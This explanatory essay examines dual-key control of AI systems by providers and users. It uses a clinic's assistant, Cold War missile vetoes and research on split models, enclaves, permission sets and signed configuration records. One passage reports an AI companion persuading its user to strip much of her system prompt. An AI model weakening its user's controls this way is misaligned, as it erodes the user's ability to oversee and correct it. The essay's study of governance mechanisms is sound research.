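# Shared control of AI systems by provider and user: dual-key designs and silent override

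## What would it mean for a provider and a user each to hold a key?

A dual-key design for an AI system gives the provider and the user each a veto over what the system does or how it changes. The provider is the company that trains the model, runs it, or both. The user is the person or organisation the system works for, such as a hospital, a ministry or someone at home. The name comes from Cold War missile sites where officers of two countries each had a key. Most of the difficulty is in working out what the second key could physically be when one party owns the computers.

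Suppose a clinic uses a large language model to draft answers to patients' questions about their medicines. The staff spent two months checking one version against old cases, so they know where it is too cautious and which drug interactions it tends to miss. The provider wants to move all its customers to a new version, which it considers safer and which costs less to run. The clinic wants to keep the old version because its checks apply only to that one. If the provider runs the model, it can make the update, and the clinic can accept it or switch providers. If the clinic ran the model on its own machines, the provider could only recommend the update. Under a dual-key rule, the update would go ahead only if both approved it.

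### From the weights to the reply

The system that the clinic's staff call "the model" has several parts, and different people can change different ones. Its core is the weights, which are numbers set by training. They determine the probability of every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given some text. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes what a finished product adds to that core.

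The product first assembles a context: the system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message, often out of the user's sight), the question itself, and any retrieved documents or tool results. Filters may check this input. The weights then turn the context into probabilities for possible next words, and a sampling rule picks words from them, with settings such as temperature controlling how predictable the choices are. More filters may check the output. The software displays whatever passes or treats it as a command to a tool, such as a query to the appointments database, and feeds the tool's result into the next prompt.

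Lin points out that the familiar "assistant voice" is due in good part to low-temperature settings and long, cautious system prompts. A provider can therefore give the clinic a noticeably different assistant by changing these, without touching the weights. Lin also argues that safety training is not a removable filter on a neutral core, contrary to the common picture, because fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge. If so, the clinic must approve or refuse the retrained weights as a whole, since it cannot accept the safety changes and decline the rest.

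Many services also have a router, software that decides which model gets each request. *The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (2026), a paper from an open router project called vLLM Semantic Router, describes routing on thirteen types of signal, including keywords, language and subject. Such a router can block a request, send it to a model with a better factual record, or log it for a compliance audit. The paper's example of something to log is a request for specialised advice, and almost all of the clinic's requests are of that kind.

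Routing between models already affects medical questions. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that hand higher-risk requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). An Anthropic help page lists toxicology and virology among the subjects that may trigger the switch, so a nurse asking about an overdose could well get an answer from Opus 4.8. Anthropic intends the switch to be visible to users. The same page dates one revision of the biology classifier to 6 August 2026, when Anthropic released no new Fable model.

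Even naming the weights exactly does not name the system. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains, and differ in their safeguards: anyone can use the first, while only vetted people and organisations get direct access to the second. The useful unit for a veto is therefore the configuration, meaning everything that fixes the system's behaviour: weights, system prompt, filters, routing rules, sampling settings and tool permissions. In a hosted service, control over it typically divides like this:

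| Layer | What it does | Who can alter it when the provider hosts the model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model learned in training | Provider |
| Router | Picks the model that answers | Provider, plus the clinic for any router of its own |
| System prompt | Sets role, tone and limits | Whoever builds the product; the provider may add text |
| Filters | Stop or divert some inputs and outputs | Provider; the clinic can add filters but cannot remove the provider's |
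| Sampling settings | Make the wording more or less predictable | Provider, and the clinic where the interface allows it |
| Tools | Let the system look things up or act | Whoever runs the tool, often the clinic |

If the clinic bought its assistant from a software firm that builds on the provider's model, there is a third company to account for. That firm, the operator, usually writes the system prompt, and the clinic may never see it.

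### Whose machines

Installing the model on the clinic's own hardware gives the clinic control over nearly every item in that table. The clinic can keep the old version for as long as the hardware lasts. It can also delete the filters or retrain the model on whatever it likes, and the provider would have no direct way to find out.

Providers keep their models on their own servers partly for commercial reasons and partly because they worry about misuse. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this practice its name, with OpenAI's GPT-3 as an early example. Shevlane argues that because a model is both a file people can copy and a tool people can use, a developer that hands over the file can't share just enough to allow only some uses. The recipient knows either too little to use the model at all or enough to use it for anything. For example, Microsoft researchers released the chatbot DialoGPT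 without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive, but users could find substitute code online. A developer also can't take a file back or stop recipients from passing it on.

A developer that offers its model through an interface can vet customers, monitor their use, cap it and cut them off. It can also change the rules later and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. That flexibility is much of the attraction for a provider, but it is the problem for the clinic, because the provider could also withdraw a useful capability overnight.

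Shevlane considers controls that travel with an installed copy. Researchers have built models that perform well only when someone supplies a secret key, and others with extra weights that wreck performance if anyone modifies them. Shevlane still calls local control an uphill struggle. The chapter is from 2022 and the methods it lists are older, but whoever has the machine still has time and privacy to work on what is inside it.

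Some arrangements are mixed. *ComplianceGate* (2026), a design for regulated industries, puts a small classifier (about 134 million parameters) and a router inside a private network. Together they decide which model should receive a query, and where that model should run, before the query reaches any large model. A clinic could use such a gate to keep certain questions from leaving its network, but it could not tell from the gate alone whether a model hosted outside the network was still the one it had tested.

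Structured access can be criticized for concentrating power in developers' hands. Shevlane replies that open release doesn't give users that power either, because each user can do as they like with their own copy but has no say in how anyone else uses the technology. Shevlane proposes putting structured access inside a wider framework, with governments or independent bodies setting standards for who gets what, but doesn't suggest giving individual customers a veto.

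### Keys and overrides

A key here is a party's power to block an action or a change, but not to command one. The clinic could use its key to stop the provider from replacing the old version, but not to make the provider pay for servers to run that version forever. If the provider openly shuts the service down, the clinic still loses the old version, but strictly speaking the provider has not forced the update through.

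Under the dual-key rule, an action or change goes ahead only if both the provider and the user approve it. The logic is a simple "and", but "change" and "approve" need careful definitions. Blocking an action is also quite different from blocking a change. If the assistant tries to send a patient a message through the clinic's own software, the clinic can make that software wait for a human's approval. The software is then the enforcement point, the place where someone or something physically allows or stops the action, and the clinic owns it. An update to a hosted model happens in the provider's data centre, where the clinic owns no enforcement point.

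An override occurs when one party defeats the other's veto. If the provider tells the clinic in writing that it will move the clinic to the new version on Monday despite the clinic's refusal, the override is open. The clinic can object, go to a lawyer, switch supplier, or stop using the assistant for patients until it has tested again. If the provider keeps the old version's name on the service but runs new weights, the override is silent. The clinic gets no evidence of the change and goes on trusting checks that no longer apply. Users can also override providers silently. For example, a clinic with an installed copy might promise to keep the provider's filter on dosage advice and then remove it without telling the provider.

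A dispute can be entirely about whether users are told of a restriction. The newsletter item *Behold Mythos!* describes how Claude Fable 5, at launch, gave degraded answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI. After criticism, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make these safeguards visible, and apologised: "We made the wrong tradeoff". No customer had a veto over the restriction, so strictly speaking nobody's key was overridden. But the company kept the restriction and changed only whether users could see it, which suggests that the secrecy was a separate grievance.

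### The missiles behind the metaphor

Between 1959 and 1963 Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) operated 60 American-built Thor missiles, each with a 1.44-megaton warhead that stayed in American custody. Under an agreement of February 1958, the two governments had to decide jointly whether to launch them. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how this worked. Orders came down separate American and British chains of command. At the site, an RAF officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so each government had a "physical veto".

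The dual-key arrangement for the Thor missiles worked only if neither side could reach the weapon without the other's key. Twigge and Scott show that the missiles did not always meet this condition.

The first plan was to store the warheads away from the missiles, which would have made the American veto very strong. But readying the missiles would then have taken 57 hours with the warheads at one central base, or 24 hours with them at the main missile bases, compared with 15 minutes if they were already fitted. British intelligence expected only about 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. So the decision in May 1960 was to fit the warheads, despite a warning to the US Secretary of State that "the only real control is possession of one of the firing keys". That same year, an RAF launch officer leaned on the American keyway and accidentally armed a Thor missile. The manufacturer and the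 US Air Force began fixing the fault in every missile. Another launch officer remembered looking for ways around the dual key as "a game we all played", apparently in a constructive spirit.

In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the nuclear weapons in NATO commands (White House, *National Security Action Memorandum No 160*, 1962). The Thor missiles, which were outside NATO command, never got them. Twigge and Scott think it "perhaps not impossible" that British crews could have armed their missiles in a crisis. They find it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have bypassed the British veto, because only one American took part in a launch. Although each side held a key, the side that staffed the site had the better chance of bypassing the other's.

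The keys also controlled only the launch of the missiles, so they did not prevent Britain from readying them alone. During the Cuban missile crisis, the head of RAF Bomber Command had 59 of the 60 Thors brought to 15 minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the Americans. The American air division in Britain would have known about it, though, so this unilateral step was at least visible to the other side.

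Twenty years later Britain argued about this again, over American cruise missiles. In a Commons debate in February, recorded in Hansard (1983), the opposition MP William Rodgers asked for a dual key, under which no missile could be armed or launched without separate decisions by the President and the Prime Minister, each carried out by that country's own personnel. The minister, Peter Blaker, answered that every dual-key system rested on divided ownership, with one country owning and operating the missile, aircraft or gun and the other owning the warhead. Physical locks were optional. With cruise missiles, the United States would own and operate everything, and Britain would rely on an understanding from the early 1950s that any use of the bases was a joint decision. In May the Prime Minister, Margaret Thatcher, gave an assurance, also in Hansard (1983), that no nuclear weapon would be fired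 from British territory without the Prime Minister's agreement.

That veto rests on a promise. Another MP, David Penhaligon, had asked in the February debate for a "physical 'No'", arguing that a maverick President could otherwise fire the missiles regardless of what Britain wanted. Promises of this kind can hold for decades, but they can also lapse. The wartime Quebec Agreement bound Britain and the United States not to launch nuclear attacks without each other's consent, and the National Security Archive records that a 1946 American law ended it. A physical veto costs more. Blaker said a real key would cost hundreds of millions of pounds and require well over 1,000 extra service personnel, because Britain would have had to buy and run the missiles. Rodgers doubted that Washington would insist on a purchase, and Blaker conceded that the government had not discussed it with the Americans.

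By Blaker's test, the clinic's hosted assistant is like the cruise missile, because the provider owns and runs the whole model and the clinic has at most a promise. If the model were installed on the clinic's machines, the provider would be the one relying on a promise. In an arrangement like Thor's, each party would hold a part that the system can't work without. The clinic already has something like this for actions, since the assistant can't read a patient's record or send a message unless the clinic's software allows it, but the provider needs nothing from the clinic to make the update.

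## Who has proposed sharing control in this way?

No public design appears to give an ordinary user a key equal to the provider's. Some of the closest proposals share a veto among institutions. Others let users block an AI system's actions but give them no say over updates.

A proposal can give a party a veto without giving it much control. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026), a framework for working out who controls high-risk automated systems, treats each veto as applying only to a particular path to an action. For example, the clinic's power to hold messages in its own software is ineffective if the provider's system can also email patients directly. The framework also separates deciding under the current rules from changing the rules. A party that can change the rules may be able to get around a veto that looks secure.

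### Passwords and split models

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, list twenty-nine research directions that might reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. One of them is "shareable execution control", in which each stakeholder controls some aspect of how a system runs, so that all of them continue to endorse its operation. They compare this to a hiring committee, which typically rejects a candidate if one member objects strongly enough.

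In their scenario, a laboratory called the Alpha Institute worries about the risks another, the Beta Institute, might take with a new AI technology. Alpha therefore gives Beta some direct control over Alpha's use of the technology and gets similar control over Beta's. The trade works because each has something the other wants to restrain. The clinic has no such system to offer control over, so it would have to get its key another way, perhaps by paying for it.

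The simplest example in ARCHES is a program that runs only after several users have entered their passwords, so any one of them can block it by not entering theirs. But some computer has to check the passwords, and the example doesn't specify who administers it. If the provider does, it can delete the check or start another copy of the program without one. The passwords are also needed only to start the program, so someone could still change its configuration while it runs.

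Critch and Krueger expect that some stakeholders won't trust a purely cryptographic lock, and suggest physically separating the system's components and sharing them out. For a method, they cite *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018). In its basic scenario, Alice holds the first layer of a neural network and Bob holds the remaining layers. Alice runs the input through her layer and sends the resulting numbers (the activations) to Bob, who finishes the calculation. During training, Bob also sends back gradients, which Alice uses to adjust her weights. Neither can use or train the joint model alone.

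The protection is only as good as the difficulty of rebuilding the missing part. Martic and colleagues define that difficulty as a share of the original training cost:

hardness(α) = inf over T′ of E[ C′(ℓ_α) / C(ℓ_α) ]

Here ℓ_α is a target error rate, a fraction α of the way from the untrained model's error to the lowest error the trained model reached. C is the number of training steps the original model needed to reach that target. C′ is the number an attacker needs when starting from the stolen or retained part and using retraining method T′. E is an average over chance, and "inf" means the method that needs the fewest steps is used. A hardness of 0 would mean the attacker can rebuild the model with no further training, and 1 would mean rebuilding it takes as many steps as starting again.

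To measure this, the researchers trained image classifiers and game-playing agents, wiped part of each network, and retrained it. Two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, needed about 40% of their original training to recover full performance, and often far less to recover most of it. Game-playing agents were harder to rebuild, because an agent with a missing layer no longer plays well enough to generate useful experience. One agent became much easier to rebuild when the attacker had its old experience logs. The number of weights in the missing layer hardly mattered. These figures are upper bounds, since the team tried only a handful of retraining methods, and the networks are so old that the 40% figure is weak evidence about current language models.

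Even a much higher figure wouldn't help the clinic much. Splitting the model protects Alice only if Bob never had all of it, and a provider that trained the model by itself can keep a copy when it gives the clinic one layer. The provider could also retrain its own layers while they still take input from the clinic's layer, so the clinic could veto use of the model but not most changes to it. Martic and colleagues also warn that an attacker might exploit earlier activations, which Alice continually sends to Bob.

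Shared model governance was still an open research problem six years later. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, define it as distributing control so that training or using a model requires all parties to agree. Besides splitting the model, they discuss dividing each weight into shares held by different parties, and encrypting the model so that reading its results requires every party's private key. Even the best encrypted methods they cite ran about 100 times slower than ordinary deep learning. They describe a version based on secure hardware as hypothetical.

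Critch and Krueger also worry about how people would use such keys. If stakeholders shut down their components too often, the system becomes useless and nobody will want to share it. If society depends on the system, a malicious actor with access to the shutdown mechanism could threaten everyone. They therefore want access to be limited to highly secure and trustworthy institutions, and revocable if there are signs of abuse. A small clinic might not qualify, and someone using an assistant at home almost certainly wouldn't. Whoever could revoke access would also hold the stronger key. Chip-based proposals also focus on large players. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers letting any approver veto AI development, but its approvers are states and other major stakeholders.

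### A third party with the weights

An informal draft posted online in 2026 proposes removing the weights from the provider's control entirely. It treats the AI as a contractor that does what a client asks while on the job but is free to quit. The developer shapes the AI's values during training and then loses the right to edit it. A host runs working copies but may not alter them. An oversight body keeps the weights in a vault and controls the process for updating them.

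The user has power over a private store that holds the history of their work with the AI. Before the AI can carry a lesson from that store to its shared core, the user sees the original memory beside an anonymised version and can approve it, refuse it or suggest changes. If the user never replies, the lesson stays in the private store. The main exception is a safety monitor, which can report severe incidents to the oversight body.

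Because silence counts as refusal, this is a real veto in principle, but it covers only what leaves the store. Every session starts from the newest version of the AI, which has kept learning from other people's sessions. The clinic could spend two months testing one version and find a different one in use the next morning, with no right to refuse it. The AI is allowed to return to an earlier version of its weights, a power the clinic lacks.

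The draft claims that no party, including the oversight body, can secretly rewrite the AI, and that this doesn't depend on anyone behaving well. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the design, because the oversight body stores the file and runs the only approved route for changing it, which makes it the party best able to change the file secretly. The draft offers general cybersecurity protections and audits in which older versions of the AI examine newer ones, but doesn't explain how either would constrain the oversight body. The guarantee also depends on how to keep that body fair, prevent others from capturing it, and enforce its duties, all of which the draft leaves open.

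The host could also alter the model, because it normally needs the weights in usable form to run a working copy and could change that copy without changing the original in the vault. The draft leaves open whether a developer may also be a host. If it may, the company that gave up its right to edit the model would regain control of the running copies. The design would still help somewhat if the two roles were held by separate companies, because a developer could no longer push an update through by itself.

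### Rules the user chooses

*Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more direct way for individual users to block actions. A second AI, the "superego", supervises the one doing the work. The user picks from a library of rule sets called Creed Constitutions, such as vegan living, Jewish dietary law or a company's code of ethics, and sets how strictly each applies, from 1 (a gentle suggestion) to 5 (an absolute mandate). An enforcer intercepts the working AI's plans before they take effect, and the superego can then let an action through, block it, propose an alternative or ask the user. A "universal ethical floor" applies whatever the user has chosen.

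The clinic could write a constitution that forbids sending dosage advice before a pharmacist has seen it, and set it to 5. An action would then go ahead only if both the clinic's rule and the floor allowed it, which is a dual-key rule for actions. At lower settings, the clinic's rule would only be advisory.

Watson and colleagues built a working prototype and connected it to Anthropic's Claude models. It cut harm scores by up to 98.3% on two benchmarks of harmful requests, HarmBench and AgentHarm, and with Claude Sonnet 4 it refused everything in AgentHarm's harmful set. These results are encouraging evidence for the floor but much weaker evidence for the user's key, because most providers would want these requests refused anyway. A test of the clinic's key would use harmless requests that break the clinic's own rules.

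Who controls the enforcer matters more than the scores. Watson and colleagues put the superego outside the model, so a clinic could in principle run it on its own computers. That would stop the provider from switching off the clinic's rules, but it would also let the clinic switch off the floor. In the Claude version, the user's choices are sent to the AI service much as login details are, and the superego or a compatible host applies them. If the provider runs that host, the clinic relies on the provider's software to enforce the clinic's veto. It also matters who may rewrite the floor, since that party could block more and more of the clinic's work without asking.

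Owning the system that enforces the rules isn't enough if the rules are only text that the model reads. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of ten people who built or modified their own AI companions, found that many of their controls were only advisory. One participant removed much of her system prompt at the agent's "strong suggestion". Two others could do little but use their companions less when corrections didn't hold. The study recommends confirmation for each action, read-only modes, and refusals stored as configured rules outside the prompt. Six of the ten participants weren't programmers, so the software would need to have these controls built in.

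A stop button gives the user a more limited share of control. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) examines controls that let users pause or stop an agent, or take over its task, and considers how regulators could use them. The effect of stopping an agent depends largely on whether the software aborts, finishes or tries to undo a step already under way. It cannot recall a message that has already reached a patient. In a hosted product, the button works only if the provider's software carries out the command.

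### Two signatures on one computation

Providers already have rules for two-key control of model weights, but they hold both keys themselves. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for two authorised people to approve sensitive operations on a model, at least one of whom should be a designated custodian if the operation involves the weights. This is meant to stop a rogue or compromised employee. In principle a customer could appoint the second person, although the standard does not provide for this.

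*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) applies the general idea between organisations. Several parties want a joint result from data they won't show one another, so they give the data to a model in a sealed environment. They must first agree on the model, where information may flow, and limits on the inputs and outputs. A party that objects to any of these terms can withhold its data. The proposal assumes that the environment is secure.

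OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried something similar in a 2024 pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot. One side had a model and the other had confidential test questions. A researcher first wrote the evaluation code using mock versions of both. Each organisation then reviewed the code and the rules for its use, and signed what it approved. After that, the model and the questions went, encrypted, into an enclave, a sealed area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The enclave ran the agreed code, sent out the results and shut down.

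The stand-in materials were GPT-2, a public model from 2019, and five rows of a biology dataset. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the materials, running the code and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest reaching agreement. Half an hour would be reasonable for approving a new version of the clinic's assistant, but too long for approving every message to a patient.

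Later pilots used real secrets. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind let first the evaluation group AVERI and then Singapore's AI safety institute test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite this way. The evaluators never saw the weights, and Google DeepMind never saw their prompts or the model's responses.

Of these arrangements, this is the closest to the Thor missiles, because each side supplies something the job requires. But the second party, an evaluator with its own secret test, approves only one run of agreed code and has no say over the model Google later serves to customers. Both sides must also trust the hardware and whoever vouches for it, which in the first pilot meant NVIDIA and Microsoft.

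| Proposal | Who holds a key | What they can block | Who enforces it | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared passwords (Critch and Krueger) | Several stakeholders, mainly institutions | Starting the system | Whoever runs the password check | Who that is, and who can revoke a key |
| Split model (Martic and colleagues) | Each holder of a part | Use and joint training of the whole | The missing weights | Secret copies, and changes to one's own part |
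| Weights in a vault (2026 draft) | Oversight body and user | Updates (body); data leaving the private store (user) | Mostly the oversight body | Who controls the body, and whether developers may host |
| Superego (Watson and colleagues) | User and author of the floor | Single actions | Whoever runs the enforcer | Who that is, and who may change the floor |
| Enclave pilots (OpenMined) | Model owner and evaluator | One run of agreed code | Secure hardware | Any use beyond evaluation |

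### Loyalty instead of a key

Several legal scholars and designers would rather make the provider or the AI loyal to the user than give the user a veto. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) starts from the common law, under which an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal, and must act for that person's benefit. AI agents often fail to do this, for instance by using confidential information for marketing. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) applies the duty to hidden system prompts. If a platform's shopping assistant is secretly told to favour certain sellers and so passes over a lower price, the assistant is working partly for the platform, and the user has suffered a harm under agency law.

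*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) places the duty on the developer, which must act in users' interest when it controls features that affect them. A developer that lets its interest in engagement override the user's interest is in breach even if nobody is hurt. Correcting the resulting behaviour doesn't remove the conflict, because the developer keeps both its interest in engagement and its control over the features. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) applies similar standards to the conversational agent. The agent would have to disclose conflicts of interest, and could refuse the user's requests, for example on self-harm. It would also need the user's explicit permission to pass information to third parties, except in extraordinary cases such as criminal investigations. This permission rule resembles a key, though the user would be relying on the agent to follow it.

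A duty of loyalty has one clear advantage over a veto, which is that it applies whether or not the user is watching. Users can't refuse what they don't notice, and in a long series of conversations they can't reliably tell whose interests each reply serves. But the duty wouldn't settle the clinic's dispute over the update, because a provider that sincerely thinks the new version is safer could force it through without being disloyal.

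## How can the two vetoes be written down precisely?

Suppose the provider wants to add a content filter to the clinic's assistant. The filter would block any reply that mentions a dose above the maximum in the medicine's leaflet, because people using the same model elsewhere have been asking it about overdoses. The clinic objects because some of its palliative care patients take more than that on a specialist's instructions, and staff use the assistant to answer their questions. If each side has a key, whether the clinic can veto the filter depends on what the keys cover, which a rule like "both parties must agree" doesn't specify.

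### Three things to veto

A veto can cover a single output or action, such as one message to one patient; a configuration change, such as the new filter; or access to the user's data, for instance whether the provider may store patients' questions or train on them. A contract should treat these separately, since a party can hold one veto without the others.

An action that alters an AI system's configuration should fall under the rule for changes, even if it looks like ordinary work. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where AI agents help scientists run computing workflows. By default, an agent can edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but it must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory. Otherwise it could edit its own configuration and so change which actions need permission.

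Data is different because, as Wei and Xiong (2026) point out in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, withdrawing permission to read something doesn't recall what has already gone out. So the clinic's data veto has to take effect before the data leaves. In a hosted service, the veto can't cover everything, because the provider's computers ordinarily have to read a question to answer it. The clinic can still refuse storage, training, review by the provider's staff and transfer to other companies, but once the text is on the provider's machines, the clinic relies on the provider to respect those refusals.

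### Only what both permit

The rule for actions is short. Let P be the set of actions the provider permits and U the set the user permits. The system may do only what lies in both:

allowed = P ∩ U

Suppose the provider permits the assistant to quote doses and send messages to patients, but not to write prescriptions. The clinic wants to allow prescriptions too, but forbids any message that a pharmacist hasn't approved. The assistant may then quote doses and send approved messages, and nothing else. If the clinic adds prescriptions to U, nothing changes, because they aren't in P.

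Since P ∩ U is never larger than P or U, either party can narrow what the assistant may do, but neither can widen it alone. Neither can compel an action, because the rule permits the actions in P ∩ U without requiring them. Either party can also end the arrangement by emptying its own set, so the clinic can't use its key to force the provider to keep serving it.

Combining rules from different owners is an old problem in computer security. In *A Modular Approach to Composing Access Control Policies*, Bonatti, De Capitani di Vimercati and Samarati worked on combining restrictions from different sources. Backes, Dürmuth and Steinwandt proposed an algebra for the privacy policies of cooperating companies, with "and" as one of its operators. For AI agents, Wei and Xiong prove that if a request has to pass two checkpoints in a row, only effects that both permit can occur. The proof is simple,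 because any effect that occurs must have got past both. But it assumes that every action goes through the checkpoints, and that each checkpoint has a complete list of the effects a request could cause.

The same theorem shows how a restriction can be lost when a rule is translated from one system to another. Suppose the clinic's rule is "send dosage advice only after a pharmacist approves it", but the provider's settings page has only a switch for "may send messages". The switch can't express the approval condition, so translation drops it. The system then enforces P ∩ τ(U), where τ(U) is the translated rule, and τ(U) is larger than U whenever translation has dropped a restriction that mattered. The clinic could avoid this by enforcing the condition in its own software, or by insisting that the provider's system reject any rule it can't express.

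P and U can list either tools or effects, and Wei and Xiong argue for effects. An effect specifies the action, its target, any recipients, and the amount. Permission to use an email tool covers every email to anyone, whereas permission to send a certain summary to Alice doesn't let the assistant copy in Bob, even if a malicious document tells it to. They also want the system to refuse any request whose effects are unknown. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) illustrates the same default, under which the system denies whatever no rule explicitly permits. This default protects the clinic when the provider adds an unforeseen tool, because the tool stays outside U until the clinic puts it in.

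Sets alone don't limit totals. Wei and Xiong give the example of two agents that are each permitted one purchase and together buy two things. If the clinic wants at most one reminder per patient per day, all its assistants need a shared count of the reminders sent.

The rule is also much easier to apply to tool calls than to prose. Software can check an email's recipient exactly, but a person or a classifier has to judge whether a paragraph amounts to dosage advice, and both make mistakes.

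### Filling in the two sets

Users find it hard to say in advance what belongs in U. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants could write standing rules for an agent, and they chose "ask" for most of them. Many actions that exceeded their original requests then went ahead because participants approved them when asked. A clinic that sets every rule to "ask" formally holds a key, but its staff make each decision in a hurry between patients.

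*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends requiring fresh approval only for high-consequence actions, such as external messages, payments and deletions, because too many prompts lead people to approve mechanically. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, has a scale that could help identify these actions: R0 (no external effect), R1 (automatically reversible), R2 (reversible only with effort or compensation) and R3 (irreversible). The clinic could permit R0 and R1 actions outright and require a pharmacist's approval for R3 actions, which would include any message a patient might act on.

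Users also change their minds, so the clinic's key gives it little control unless it can remove things from U at any time. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found that few of the research systems let users edit or revoke permissions they had granted, although most of the commercial agents it examined did.

Wang (2026) argues in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that providers should limit what models can do, while the organisation that bears the consequences should decide whether a particular action goes ahead. A provider may understand the model's dangers best, but it doesn't know a hospital's legal duties or its internal chain of approval. This is a sensible guide to filling in P and U, but it doesn't resolve the filter dispute, because a reply about a high dose is both a possible overdose instruction and a routine part of one patient's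 care. Wang would also give the deploying organisation the final say over actions, which nobody has under a dual-key rule.

### When a veto is also a change

The filter exposes a conflict in the dual-key rule. If the provider may remove any action from P at any time, it can remove replies about high doses, and the filter is how it does so. On this reading, the provider is using its own key and the clinic has no say. But the filter is also part of the configuration, which neither side is supposed to change alone.

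One solution is to let either party restrict what the system can do after giving notice, and to require both parties' approval only for changes that expand what it can do. Safety teams would probably like this. The clinic would have to be told about the filter but couldn't refuse it. Somebody would also have to decide which changes only restrict the system. A filter that passes blocked questions to a weaker model does more than that, because the weaker model will give replies that the clinic has never tested. Even a filter that only blocks questions can do harm if a carer needs the answer at night.

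The stricter solution is to require both approvals for every change, including restrictions. The provider then can't add the filter against the clinic's wishes, but it can still refuse to serve the clinic without it, so the clinic can't use its veto to force the provider to continue unfiltered service. The drawback is that when the provider comes to consider something dangerous, it can withdraw permission only by refusing service. The rest of the specification uses the stricter version and leaves aside any exception for emergencies.

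### A record that both sides sign

To control changes, the two parties need an exact description of what they agreed to. They can use a configuration record, which contains a fingerprint of each part of the system. A fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from a file, also called a cryptographic hash. Altering one character of the file gives a different code, and finding another file with the same code is practically impossible. The clinic's record might look like this, with h standing for "fingerprint of":

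record n = [ h(weights), h(system prompt), h(filters), h(routing rules), h(sampling settings), h(tool permissions), h(record n − 1), start date ]

The record is valid only if both the provider and the clinic have signed it. It also includes the fingerprint of the previous record, which fixes the order of versions, so neither side can later insert or remove a version without breaking the chain.

The provider can get a signature without revealing its filter's contents, because the clinic can sign the fingerprint alone. But the clinic could learn from the fingerprint only whether the filter had changed, not how. To make an informed decision, the clinic would also need a description of the change and a chance to run the new configuration on its old cases.

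Each party needs its own signing key. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) tested signed lists of requirements that one AI agent hands to another. Its test software held a single secret key and was the only signer and the only verifier. That's fine when one team runs everything, but it would be useless between a provider and a clinic, because anyone who can check that kind of signature can also forge it.

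Where the software checks for approval also matters. *ContextNest* (2026), a system for managing the documents that AI agents rely on, can prevent people from approving versions they wrote. It enforces this rule at the point where a document's status changes rather than in the user interface, so tampering with the interface doesn't bypass it. Similarly, an "approve" button on the clinic's screen would achieve little if the provider's engineers could install the filter without anyone pressing it.

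### What the record has to list

In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested a record of this general type. They fingerprinted each of six parts of an AI system and compared the declared record with the one observed when the system ran. The check caught every change to a listed part but none to unlisted parts. In one test, raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed a third of the outputs, and adding an instruction to the chat template (the fixed text that software wraps around a conversation before the model reads it) changed 77.5% of them, but the record still matched both times.

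The clinic should therefore insist on a long list of components. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) names several more parts of a hosted system that a provider can change, including the tokenizer (which splits text into units the model can process), the sources the system retrieves documents from, and the inference budget (how much computation the model may use on an answer). The paper also distinguishes family names such as "GPT-5", which refer to a product line, from snapshot identifiers, which should each refer to one fixed version. If the contract promises the clinic only a product line, the provider can still change almost everything.

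A long list would require the clinic to sign for many harmless edits, and busy staff might start signing without reading. When Su and colleagues reworded a system prompt without changing its meaning, every decision stayed the same, but the record no longer matched. A minor software patch had the same result. The two sides could exempt certain kinds of edit in advance, but someone would then have to classify each edit. If the provider did this alone, it could label the new filter a patch and install it without the clinic's signature.

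Checking the record once a month is also not enough. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026) reports that an automatic file migration changed the weights of locally run models during an experiment, without the operator doing anything. The researchers concluded that they needed to record the model's provenance with every response and discard runs where it was missing or had changed. The case also shows that owning the machine doesn't guarantee that the model on it stays the same.

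For actions, *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a small signed record for each tool request. It can list the model, the tool, the scope of access, the policy in force, the routing and a timestamp. If each record also included the fingerprint of the current configuration record, the clinic could tie any message it sent to a configuration it had approved, provided the records match what actually ran, which has to be proved separately.

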